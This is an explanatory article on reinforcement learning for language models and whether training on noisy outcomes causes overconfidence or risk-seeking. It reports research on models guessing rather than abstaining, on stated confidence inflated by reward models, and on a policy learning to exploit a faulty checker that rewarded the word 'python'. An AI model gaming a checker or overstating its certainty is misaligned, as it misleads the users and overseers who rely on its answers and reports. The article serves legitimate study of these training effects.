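# Does training on single noisy outcomes make AI models overconfident or risk-seeking?

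## Learning from outcomes that are partly luck

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text. In one common form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the attempt, for instance by comparing the model's answer with an answer key or by running code the model wrote.

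Forecasts, laboratory experiments and trades differ from arithmetic in that the same attempt can turn out well one time and badly another. Researchers now train models on such results anyway. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people trade contracts on future events, and scored each forecast against what happened. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, did the same with gene-silencing experiments, where the model had to estimate how likely a given gene was to have a strong effect on cells. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live system that generates about 2,000 forecasting questions a day and trains models on the answers once the outcomes are known.

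Training on single noisy outcomes might teach a model to overstate its certainty, or to prefer actions whose results vary widely. Results on overconfidence are mixed. Bereket and Leskovec got severely overconfident forecasts from one popular algorithm and well-calibrated forecasts from two others, on the same data. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm from the same family as the one that produced overconfident forecasts, on about 2,100 Polymarket questions, and report that calibration improved by 30–40%.

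### How a score becomes an update

A rollout is one complete attempt, which for a forecaster means the whole text from the first word of reasoning to the final probability. The reward is the number that the attempt earns. Engineers call the model a policy, since it assigns a probability to every rollout it might produce. A policy-gradient method samples rollouts and shifts those probabilities in proportion to how well each one scored:

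$$\hat g = (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the rollout, and π the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to y. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. R is the reward, and b is a reference level called the baseline. The difference R − b estimates the advantage, which *ExTra* (2026) defines as how much better a sampled response is than the policy's expected response to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and one near zero barely changes its probability. The formula treats the whole response as a single action. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that this suits language models because the reward arrives only when the text is complete.

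Subtracting a good baseline from the reward makes the updates vary less without changing their average, as long as the baseline does not depend on which rollout the policy sampled. The probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to one, so raising some means lowering others. The gradients of the rollouts' log-probabilities, weighted by probability, therefore sum to zero, and multiplying them all by the same baseline still gives zero.

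The three algorithms that matter most here differ in how they calculate the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward and compares each result with that prediction. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the most popular choices for language models, samples several rollouts for one prompt and compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. This division can change the direction of the update as well as its size.

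An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true gradient of expected reward. Bereket and Leskovec classify RLOO as unbiased, and also PPO when the second network serves only as a baseline. GRPO is biased when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, its average update is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient for a group of G rollouts. With four rollouts, the average update points the right way but is three-quarters as long as it should be, and a larger learning rate can correct the length.

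Reducing the bias in PPO's advantage estimate increases its scatter, and Ahmadian and colleagues found evidence that bias does more harm. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preference data with several settings of the estimate, and the setting with the least bias and the most scatter reached the highest reward. But a learned reward model scored the responses, and it always gives the same text the same score, so the scatter came from the sampling of rollouts and not from luck in the outcomes.

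### Stated belief and choice

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events it puts at 70% happen. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups the forecasts into bins by stated probability and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Suppose a model makes 60 forecasts of 70%, of which 42 come true, and 40 forecasts of 90%, of which 30 come true. The first bin has no gap and the second has a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. Turtel and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.062 for their best ensemble of trained forecasts, 0.093 for OpenAI's o1 model and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices.

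Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than the frequencies justify, such as 90% for events that happen 75% of the time, or 10% for events that happen 25% of the time. A high ECE alone does not establish overconfidence, because an underconfident forecaster who says 60% where 75% would be right also has a high ECE. Telling the two apart requires looking at the individual bins, usually in a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) traces this diagram to work by DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. A low ECE also does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who answers every question with the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts give no information about which events are more likely than others.

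The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The score depends on both how well calibrated and how informative the forecasts are. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Trainers use its negative as a reward. On Turtel and colleagues' test questions, the market scored 0.151 and the trained ensemble scored 0.190.

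A model's attitude to risk describes how it chooses between actions. When two actions have the same expected reward, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them, a risk-averse agent chooses the one with lower variance, and a risk-seeking agent chooses the one with higher variance. Reward here means the reward as the trainer defined it, so an agent that is risk-neutral about reward may be risk-averse or risk-seeking about money if the reward is a nonlinear function of profit.

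Overconfidence and risk-seeking can each occur without the other. Suppose a bet wins half the time. A model that assigns a 90% probability to winning but declines the bet is overconfident and, given its own estimate, strongly risk-averse. A model that correctly assigns 50% but chooses the bet over a sure payment of equal expected value is calibrated and risk-seeking. A third model might bet because it overestimates the chance of winning at 90%. This looks like risk-seeking, but a risk-neutral agent with the same mistaken estimate would also bet, and correcting the estimate would stop the betting.

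In the trading simulation by Turtel and colleagues, the model only forecast probabilities, and a fixed rule chose the trades. The rule bought one share if the forecast exceeded the market price and bet the other way if it was lower. At a price of 60 cents, forecasts of 75% and 95% lead to the same one-share purchase, so a forecast can be quite overconfident without changing the profit. The ensemble's $52 profit across the test set is evidence that its forecasts were often on the right side of the price, but it can't be used to measure the model's appetite for risk, because the model didn't choose the trades.

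### Luck, ignorance and bad marking

A forecast can miss for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Outcome noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in the world. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a fair die, where the best possible forecast of a six is 1/6 and studying the die can't improve it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of something one could in principle know, such as how many sides the die has. A model unsure of a theorem or a capital city has epistemic uncertainty, because the answer is fixed and more training or a better search can supply it.

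*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to search for news before it forecasts. It divides the shortfall of a forecast into the loss from available evidence the model didn't find and the loss from reporting a probability that the evidence it has doesn't support. Only the second can be overconfidence. A model that has read little may be right to forecast 55%.

The right forecast for a fair coin toss is 50%, but a training file records only the side that came up. A model that sees this result repeatedly can memorize it. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once for this reason, after finding that further passes led to severe overfitting. But Bereket and Leskovec went through their gene data 16 times, and the models trained with PPO and RLOO still gave well-calibrated forecasts for genes outside the training set.

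A grading error is a wrong score, as when a checker rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". By contrast, when an event forecast at 70% fails to happen, the recorded zero is correct, and a better checker would also record it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates two sources of grading error, wrong reference answers and faulty comparison with correct ones. Such errors are common. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct.

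The effect of grading errors on training depends on whether the model can learn to trigger them. If the errors are random, the average learning signal keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − (rate of wrong acceptances) − (rate of wrong rejections), at least for advantages that only subtract the group mean. A checker that wrongly accepts 10% and wrongly rejects 20% leaves 70% of the signal. Systematic errors can do more damage because a policy can learn to trigger them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Outcome noise differs from systematic errors because a model cannot learn to make the luck favorable, though it may learn to pick actions whose outcomes depend more on luck.

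### A safe payment and a gamble

We can work out by hand, in a small example, whether training rewards picking luckier actions. Suppose a policy has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The gamble gives 1 or 0 with equal chance, so its expected reward is also 0.5. The policy's single parameter is the log-odds of gambling, and it starts at even odds. The direction term in the formula is then +0.5 for a rollout that gambles and −0.5 for one that plays safe. Multiplying this term by the advantage gives the push on the log-odds, and a positive push means more gambling. The table shows the push for the ideal baseline of 0.5 and for a poor one of 0.3.

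| Rollout | Chance | Reward | Push, baseline 0.5 | Push, baseline 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, wins | 0.25 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Gamble, loses | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 |

Every gamble changes the policy, and with the poor baseline, every safe choice does too. A win makes gambling more likely. But the average push is zero in both columns, because the losses, together with the safe choices in the poor-baseline case, cancel the effect of the wins.

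The result also holds for riskier gambles. If the gamble instead pays 10 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise, its mean is still 0.5, but its variance is 19 times larger. A win now pushes by 4.75 and a loss by −0.25, and these cancel on average because 0.05 × 4.75 equals 0.95 × 0.25. In general, the expected push is the product of the two actions' probabilities and the difference between their mean rewards. Variance does not appear in this formula, so an unbiased policy gradient neither favors nor penalizes it.

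Variance makes the signal hard to learn from. If the original gamble won 51% of the time, it would be the better action, but the expected push toward it would be only 0.0025, a hundredth of the push from any single win or loss. An experiment by Levy gives some sense of the effect. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage, and replaced it with 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise, so an answer of 30 had a 30% chance of becoming 100. He then trained a small model on these random draws. In one run it ended up close to a model trained on the true answers. In another, with different draws, it ended up close to a model rewarded only for correct formatting. Two runs are few, but they show that the same expected signal can produce quite different models.

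Neutrality on average therefore does not guarantee that a single run stays neutral. When two actions have the same mean reward, a lucky streak can move the policy toward gambling or an unlucky one can move it away, and nothing corrects the shift. Some learning rules turn this drift into a lasting preference for the safe action. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that in reinforcement learning, the shape of the objective and the amount of noise in the gradient are not enough to predict how learning proceeds. The choice of baseline can affect the course of a whole run even though it does not change the average update.

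### Shared and independent luck

In the gamble above, each rollout had its own coin toss. Games and simulated environments often work this way, with new random events in each attempt. In forecasting, however, all the rollouts on a question share the outcome of a single event.

In Levy's die example, suppose some rollouts forecast a six at 1/6 and others at 100%. If a six comes up, the 1/6 forecast has a Brier score of 0.69 and the 100% forecast has a perfect 0, so the update favors the 100% forecast. On any other roll, the scores are 0.03 and 1. Averaged over many rolls, they are 0.14 and 0.83, so the 1/6 forecast is much better. But all the rollouts in a group are scored on the same roll, and sampling sixty instead of six does not change its outcome. Extra rollouts do help when their luck is independent. The average reward of 16 separate gambles has a standard deviation of 0.125, compared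 with 0.5 for one gamble. If all 16 depend on the same coin flip, it remains 0.5.

Independent and shared luck also affect the comparison between rollouts differently. Under independent luck, two rollouts that take the same action can receive different rewards, and the update then favors one line of reasoning over the other by chance. Identical forecasts always get the same score under shared luck, but after a "yes", every comparison within the group favors the forecast closer to 100%. Only outcomes from other questions can correct this shared bias.

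A training set can have fewer independent outcomes than tasks. Ye and colleagues have their model forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates before it is settled, which produces 3,965 tasks. The available evidence differs between dates, so the model has more to learn from, but the set still contains at most 1,028 independent outcomes. For their main test, they computed confidence intervals by resampling whole events, which avoids treating forecasts of the same event as independent.

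Shared luck does not by itself bias the update. The mean reward of the other rollouts depends on how the event turned out but not on which forecast the rollout in question made, so it is a valid baseline. This requires that the forecast not affect the event. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes real-world outcomes as independent of the model in this way, but a trading system whose orders move the price would break the condition. The trainer partly decides whether luck is shared. A simulator that reuses one random seed for a whole group produces shared luck, and so does scoring every rollout against the same recorded laboratory result.

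The zero in the table applies to an idealized procedure in which the reward reflects only what the trainer wants, the advantage estimate is unbiased, rollouts come from the current policy, and no attempts are discarded. Working systems depart from this procedure in most of these ways to reduce cost and keep training stable. The question is which departures break the neutrality, and whether they make a model overconfident, risk-seeking, or risk-averse.

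## Checking whether the reward pays for certainty

Before examining the algorithm, a trainer can work out which behavior earns the highest expected reward. If overstating certainty earns more than admitting doubt, even an unbiased algorithm will teach a model to overstate, and collecting more outcomes will not fix this. Two common rewards fail this check. A right-or-wrong score gives no credit for doubt and ignores stated confidence. A reward model trained on human preferences may give higher scores to confident wording.

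### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while abstaining earns 0, so a model should guess even when p is 1 in 365. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never optimal under such grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer. As an example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

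Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the initial training on text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This doesn't explain why models still fail to say "I don't know" after further training, which they blame on the tests that developers compete on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting doubt. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will end up with models that guess.

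"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering. For a model that is 70% sure, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

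The arithmetic is correct, but it explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A grader that checks only the answer gives the same point to "perhaps 30 September" and "certainly 30 September". It encourages specific guesses, since "sometime in autumn" gets no point, but it doesn't reward a model for sounding sure of them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same argument, that standard training will keep degrading calibration until evaluators measure it.

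Experiments that change the credit for abstaining support the basic claim about incentives. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full credit for an answer that is either correct or openly uncertain. After training with this reward, the open model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. As described, the reward would give a model full credit for abstaining on every question, but Qwen3-8B still answered almost half of them, which shows that training can move a model toward a reward's optimum and still stop well short of it.

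*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses an adjustable reward for abstaining. For example, if correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and abstaining earns 0.3, a guess earns more on average than abstaining only when it has more than a 30% chance of being right. In the experiments, moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

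### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Researchers mainly measure a model's confidence by asking the model to state it, as in "80%", or by looking up the probability the model gave to its own answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question a model gives some probability to each of A, B, C and D. Right-or-wrong rewards affect stated confidence and token probabilities differently.

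When a model gives an answer and then states its confidence, and the reward depends only on the answer, every confidence statement that could follow a given answer has the same advantage. This constant cancels out on average, as a baseline does, so the average direct push on stated confidence is zero. But the reward doesn't keep stated confidence accurate either. It can drift by chance during a run, or shift because training the answers changes parameters that the model also uses to state its confidence.

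The reward does push token probabilities toward certainty. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, given the evidence available to the model, A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. If the model answers A with probability a and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a, which is highest at a = 1. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce known correct answers, instead minimizes −0.6 log a − 0.4 log(1 − a), which is lowest at a = 0.6. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses this difference to explain why supervised fine-tuning tends to give calibrated token probabilities and reinforcement learning does not. A model that always answers A is making the best choice available, but its token probability of 100% no longer measures how likely A is to be right.

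### How human preferences can favor confident wording

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training, which is everything that follows the initial training on text, "hurts calibration significantly". The report compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the choices A to D with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The two agreed closely before post-training but not afterwards. A change in ability does not explain the result, because GPT-4's average score on a range of exams barely moved, from 73.7% to 74.0%. Post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher, and the language model trains on those scores. It also included other steps, and the comparison cannot show which step worsened calibration.

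Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) suggests that this kind of damage can be easy to repair. It reports that a model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, and that a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this. Temperature scaling divides the model's log-probabilities by a constant and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one. The researchers used a constant of 2.5 for every task, which turns a probability of 99% on one of two options into 86% and keeps the options in the same order. If one constant repairs calibration across several tasks, RLHF has mostly exaggerated the differences between options rather than reordering them. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that temperature could not undo. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that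 the shift after RLHF varies, and that predicting a separate temperature for each token improved calibration.

Both results concern token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. A trainer who plans to use stated forecasts therefore has to test them directly.

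Reward models can also affect wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open-source reward model to score answers about capital cities, varying how certain the answers sounded. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones, and emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts. People had marked down hedging without rewarding emphasis. But removing hedges is enough to make a model seem sure, since participants in another of the paper's experiments relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

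In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether reward models prefer responses with higher confidence scores. They took pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a standard test set for reward models. To one copy of each response they attached a high confidence score, drawn at random from 7 to 10, and to another a low one, from 0 to 3. The copies were otherwise identical, so quality could not explain a preference for one over the other. The reward model ArmoRM favored the high-confidence copy for 2,884 of 2,973 preferred responses and 2,598 of 2,972 rejected ones.

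The bias was strong enough to reverse many of ArmoRM's choices. When Leng and colleagues put high confidence on the rejected response and low confidence on the preferred one, ArmoRM chose the rejected response in 59% of pairs, up from 8% without confidence scores. Tulu-2-DPO-7B favored high confidence in only about 60% of the identical pairs, so the strength of the bias varies by reward model. Training data for reward models rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the bias may be partly a reaction to unfamiliar input. It would still push any language model that states its confidence during training toward stating higher confidence.

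Leng and colleagues found the expected pattern when they compared language models before and after preference training, which used either PPO or Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on the human comparisons without a separate reward model. The models' stated confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, was spread over the scale before this training and clustered near the top afterward. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a similar contrast among three models descended from Mistral-7B. The version trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the original and the supervised fine-tuned version were better calibrated.

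Leng and colleagues offer two repairs. One retrains the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school mathematics, this lowered the ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73. The other scores the response with its confidence statement removed, then adds an adjustment:

$$2 \times (\text{score} - \text{recent average score}) \times (\text{confidence} - 0.5)$$

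Confidence runs from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above the recent average gains 0.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, and a response one point below loses 0.8. This penalizes confident failure, and the repair reduced calibration error in the experiments. But the adjustment is linear in confidence, so intermediate confidence is never optimal. The model does best by stating 1 if its expected score is above the average and 0 if it is below.

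### What right-or-wrong training does to confidence

RLVR replaces the reward model with a check against an answer key. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The reward depended only on the answer, and they asked the model to state its confidence only in the final tests.

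*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues done largely at Amazon, measured token probabilities instead. The researchers compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered commonsense questions and moderated content by labeling prompts safe or unsafe. Training used 500 examples for each task, and each model was tested on the dataset it had trained on and on an unfamiliar one.

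The table shows selected results before and after right-or-wrong training. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained task (Damani and colleagues) | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other datasets (Damani and colleagues) | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
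| Qwen3-1.7B, CommonsenseQA (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 67.5% → 73.7% | 0.30 → 0.24 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 80.5% → 83.8% | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.97 → 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, content moderation (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 81.8% → 88.8% | 0.17 → 0.11 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

The ECE fell in four of the five rows, but the last column did not fall in any. The models got more answers right while remaining almost certain of everything, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. On the six datasets where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose. The Brier score on the trained task is also consistent with near-certainty. It was 0.37 after training, which is what a model that is wrong 37% of the time would get by stating 100% confidence on every question.

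The models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested were extremely overconfident before RLVR, and GRPO lowered the ECE in all twelve comparisons. The overconfidence that remained after training was therefore already there, although they write that RLVR "produces extremely overconfident models". The results of Damani and colleagues are better evidence of harm, because confidence rose on unfamiliar questions without a matching gain in accuracy.

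Supervised fine-tuning produced better calibration than GRPO in every comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's ECE to 0.07, though accuracy reached only 68.6%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before answering while the supervised models answered immediately, and reasoning itself affects token probabilities.

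Xie, Liu and Yao, who also work at Amazon, got similar results when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven tasks. The average ECE was 0.163 at the start, 0.135 after GRPO, 0.117 after DPO and 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning. After GRPO, the ECE improved slightly, and a measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.806 to 0.809, although they write in their abstract that GRPO makes confidence less reliable. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so this experiment mainly shows that supervised training can repair such a model's calibration.

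The repair lets an operator choose how cautious to make the model. Xie, Liu and Yao had the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. For the supervised model, the same change increased the rate from 1.6% to 83.5%.

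### Why the answer token shows no doubt

Yaldiz and colleagues also investigated why GRPO had not corrected the overconfidence. They sampled 64 responses per question from each untrained model and measured the probability of the decision token, which gives the final answer. That probability was above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, even when the decision was wrong.

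They argue that the decision token only restates the conclusion the reasoning has already reached. To test this, they replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning from another question that supported the opposite label, then let the model decide again. The decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability close to 1. If that probability measured uncertainty about the question, it should have fallen when the reasoning contradicted the first answer. It reflects how clearly the text points to a label, so any uncertainty about whether the text is right has to appear elsewhere, such as in how often fresh attempts reach a different conclusion.

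Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had no calibrated responses to reinforce. This is only part of the explanation, because even if the samples had included well-calibrated decision tokens, a right-or-wrong reward would have scored them only by their answers. For reinforcement learning to improve calibration, the samples would have to include a range of confidence levels, and the reward would have to vary with confidence.

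Their remedy skips the sampling and adjusts the decision token directly, while the rest of the response trains with GRPO as before. If the decision is right, an extra loss pushes its token's probability toward 1, and if it is wrong, the loss pushes all the options toward equal probabilities. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this lowered the ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.24 to 0.16 for the smallest model and from 0.15 to 0.11 for the largest. Accuracy stayed the same for the smallest model but dropped by 2.7 percentage points for the middle one. Supervised fine-tuning still had a lower ECE on both trained tasks.

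The remedy reduces overconfidence but doesn't aim for exact calibration. If a decision is right with probability p and there are K options, the additional loss is lowest when the token's probability is p + (1 − p)/K. For a safe-or-unsafe decision that is right 70% of the time, this is 0.85, while exact calibration would be 0.70. The researchers chose equal probabilities as the target for wrong decisions because pushing the token's probability lower could make the stated decision contradict the reasoning.

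### Reasoning models and recent releases

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that reason at length with ordinary models built on the same base models, across six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.084 for the ordinary model GLM-4 and 0.029 for its reasoning counterpart, with nearly equal accuracy. On another dataset, the reasoning version was less accurate but still better calibrated, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the whole effect.

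Yoon and colleagues credit the better calibration to habits such as considering alternatives and backtracking. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and got worse when they removed these habits from the text. Their study compares finished models and does not isolate the effect of the reward, so it does not contradict the results on right-or-wrong rewards. For example, one of the six models, R1-Distill-Qwen, learned by imitating another model's reasoning. Damani and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they prompted their own RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty. Its ECE on unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39.

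More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts are in statements about climate. The model was 6 percentage points overconfident with no reasoning and 21.3 points overconfident with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. The test compared the model's answers with the experts' own confidence levels, so it differs somewhat from checking answers against a key.

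Calibration varies widely among recent commercial models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester did better than all of them. On a test of logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that no model was well calibrated. At its highest confidence level, though, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one percentage point.

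Later models have not all improved. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of question answering, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels. None of these tests measured a model at successive stages of training, so they show how much overconfidence remains but not where it came from.

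### When the answer is partly luck

Most of this evidence concerns questions with fixed answers, where a model's uncertainty comes only from a lack of knowledge. It therefore shows the effect of the reward but not the effect of noisy outcomes.

The incentive to guess would be the same for uncertain events, because a guess with a 60% chance of earning credit has the same expected reward whether the doubt comes from ignorance or from chance. But noisy outcomes limit the improvement in ECE that came with higher accuracy. If each event in a set has a 60% chance of happening, no forecaster who must answer yes or no can expect to be right more than 60% of the time, however much it learns. A model that stays almost certain of its answers would still have an ECE of about 0.4. The forecasting systems of Turtel and colleagues and of Bereket and Leskovec avoid this particular problem because their rewards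 depend partly on the stated probability.

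## Rewarding stated probabilities

A reward can depend on confidence only if the model states its confidence as a number that a program can read. Trainers usually ask for this number in the prompt. Damani and colleagues tell the model to reason, give an answer, analyze what could be wrong with it, and state a confidence between 0 and 1, with each part in its own tags. An extra reward for using the tags correctly helps keep the output readable by the program. A model that forecasts whether an event will happen can skip the answer and state only the probability.

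### Why single outcomes are enough

Suppose an event has probability p given everything the model can see, and the model states q. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the model earns −(1 − q)² when the event happens and −q² when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and −(q − p)² is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability, even though every label is 0 or 1.

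Each label pushes the forecast toward 0% or 100%, and the pushes cancel when the forecast equals the share of questions that turn out "yes". The derivative of the reward with respect to the forecast q is 2(1 − q) after a "yes" and −2q after a "no". Take 100 questions that look alike to the model, 70 of which turn out "yes". At a forecast of 90%, the 70 "yes" labels push up by 0.2 each and the 30 "no" labels push down by 1.8 each. The total is 14 − 54 = −40, so the forecast falls. At 70%, the upward and downward pushes each total 42 and cancel.

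The 100 questions can all be about different events, so this also applies to events that happen only once, such as an election. In practice, p is the share of "yes" outcomes among questions that the model can't tell apart. A model that has memorized its training questions can tell them all apart, so for those questions the score rewards stating 0 or 1.

Some natural-looking penalties don't make the true probability the best forecast. If an event has probability p and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast q and the outcome, the expected reward is −p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q. This is a straight line in q, so the best forecast for an event with a 70% chance is 100%.

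The proof covers only the reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still turn a proper score into overconfident forecasts.

### The log score and rare events

The log score is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% therefore scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.3 if it doesn't. The expected reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its derivative, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, so the log score is also proper. The main difference is that a Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while a log penalty has no upper limit. A model that states 0% for an event that then happens gets a reward of −∞.

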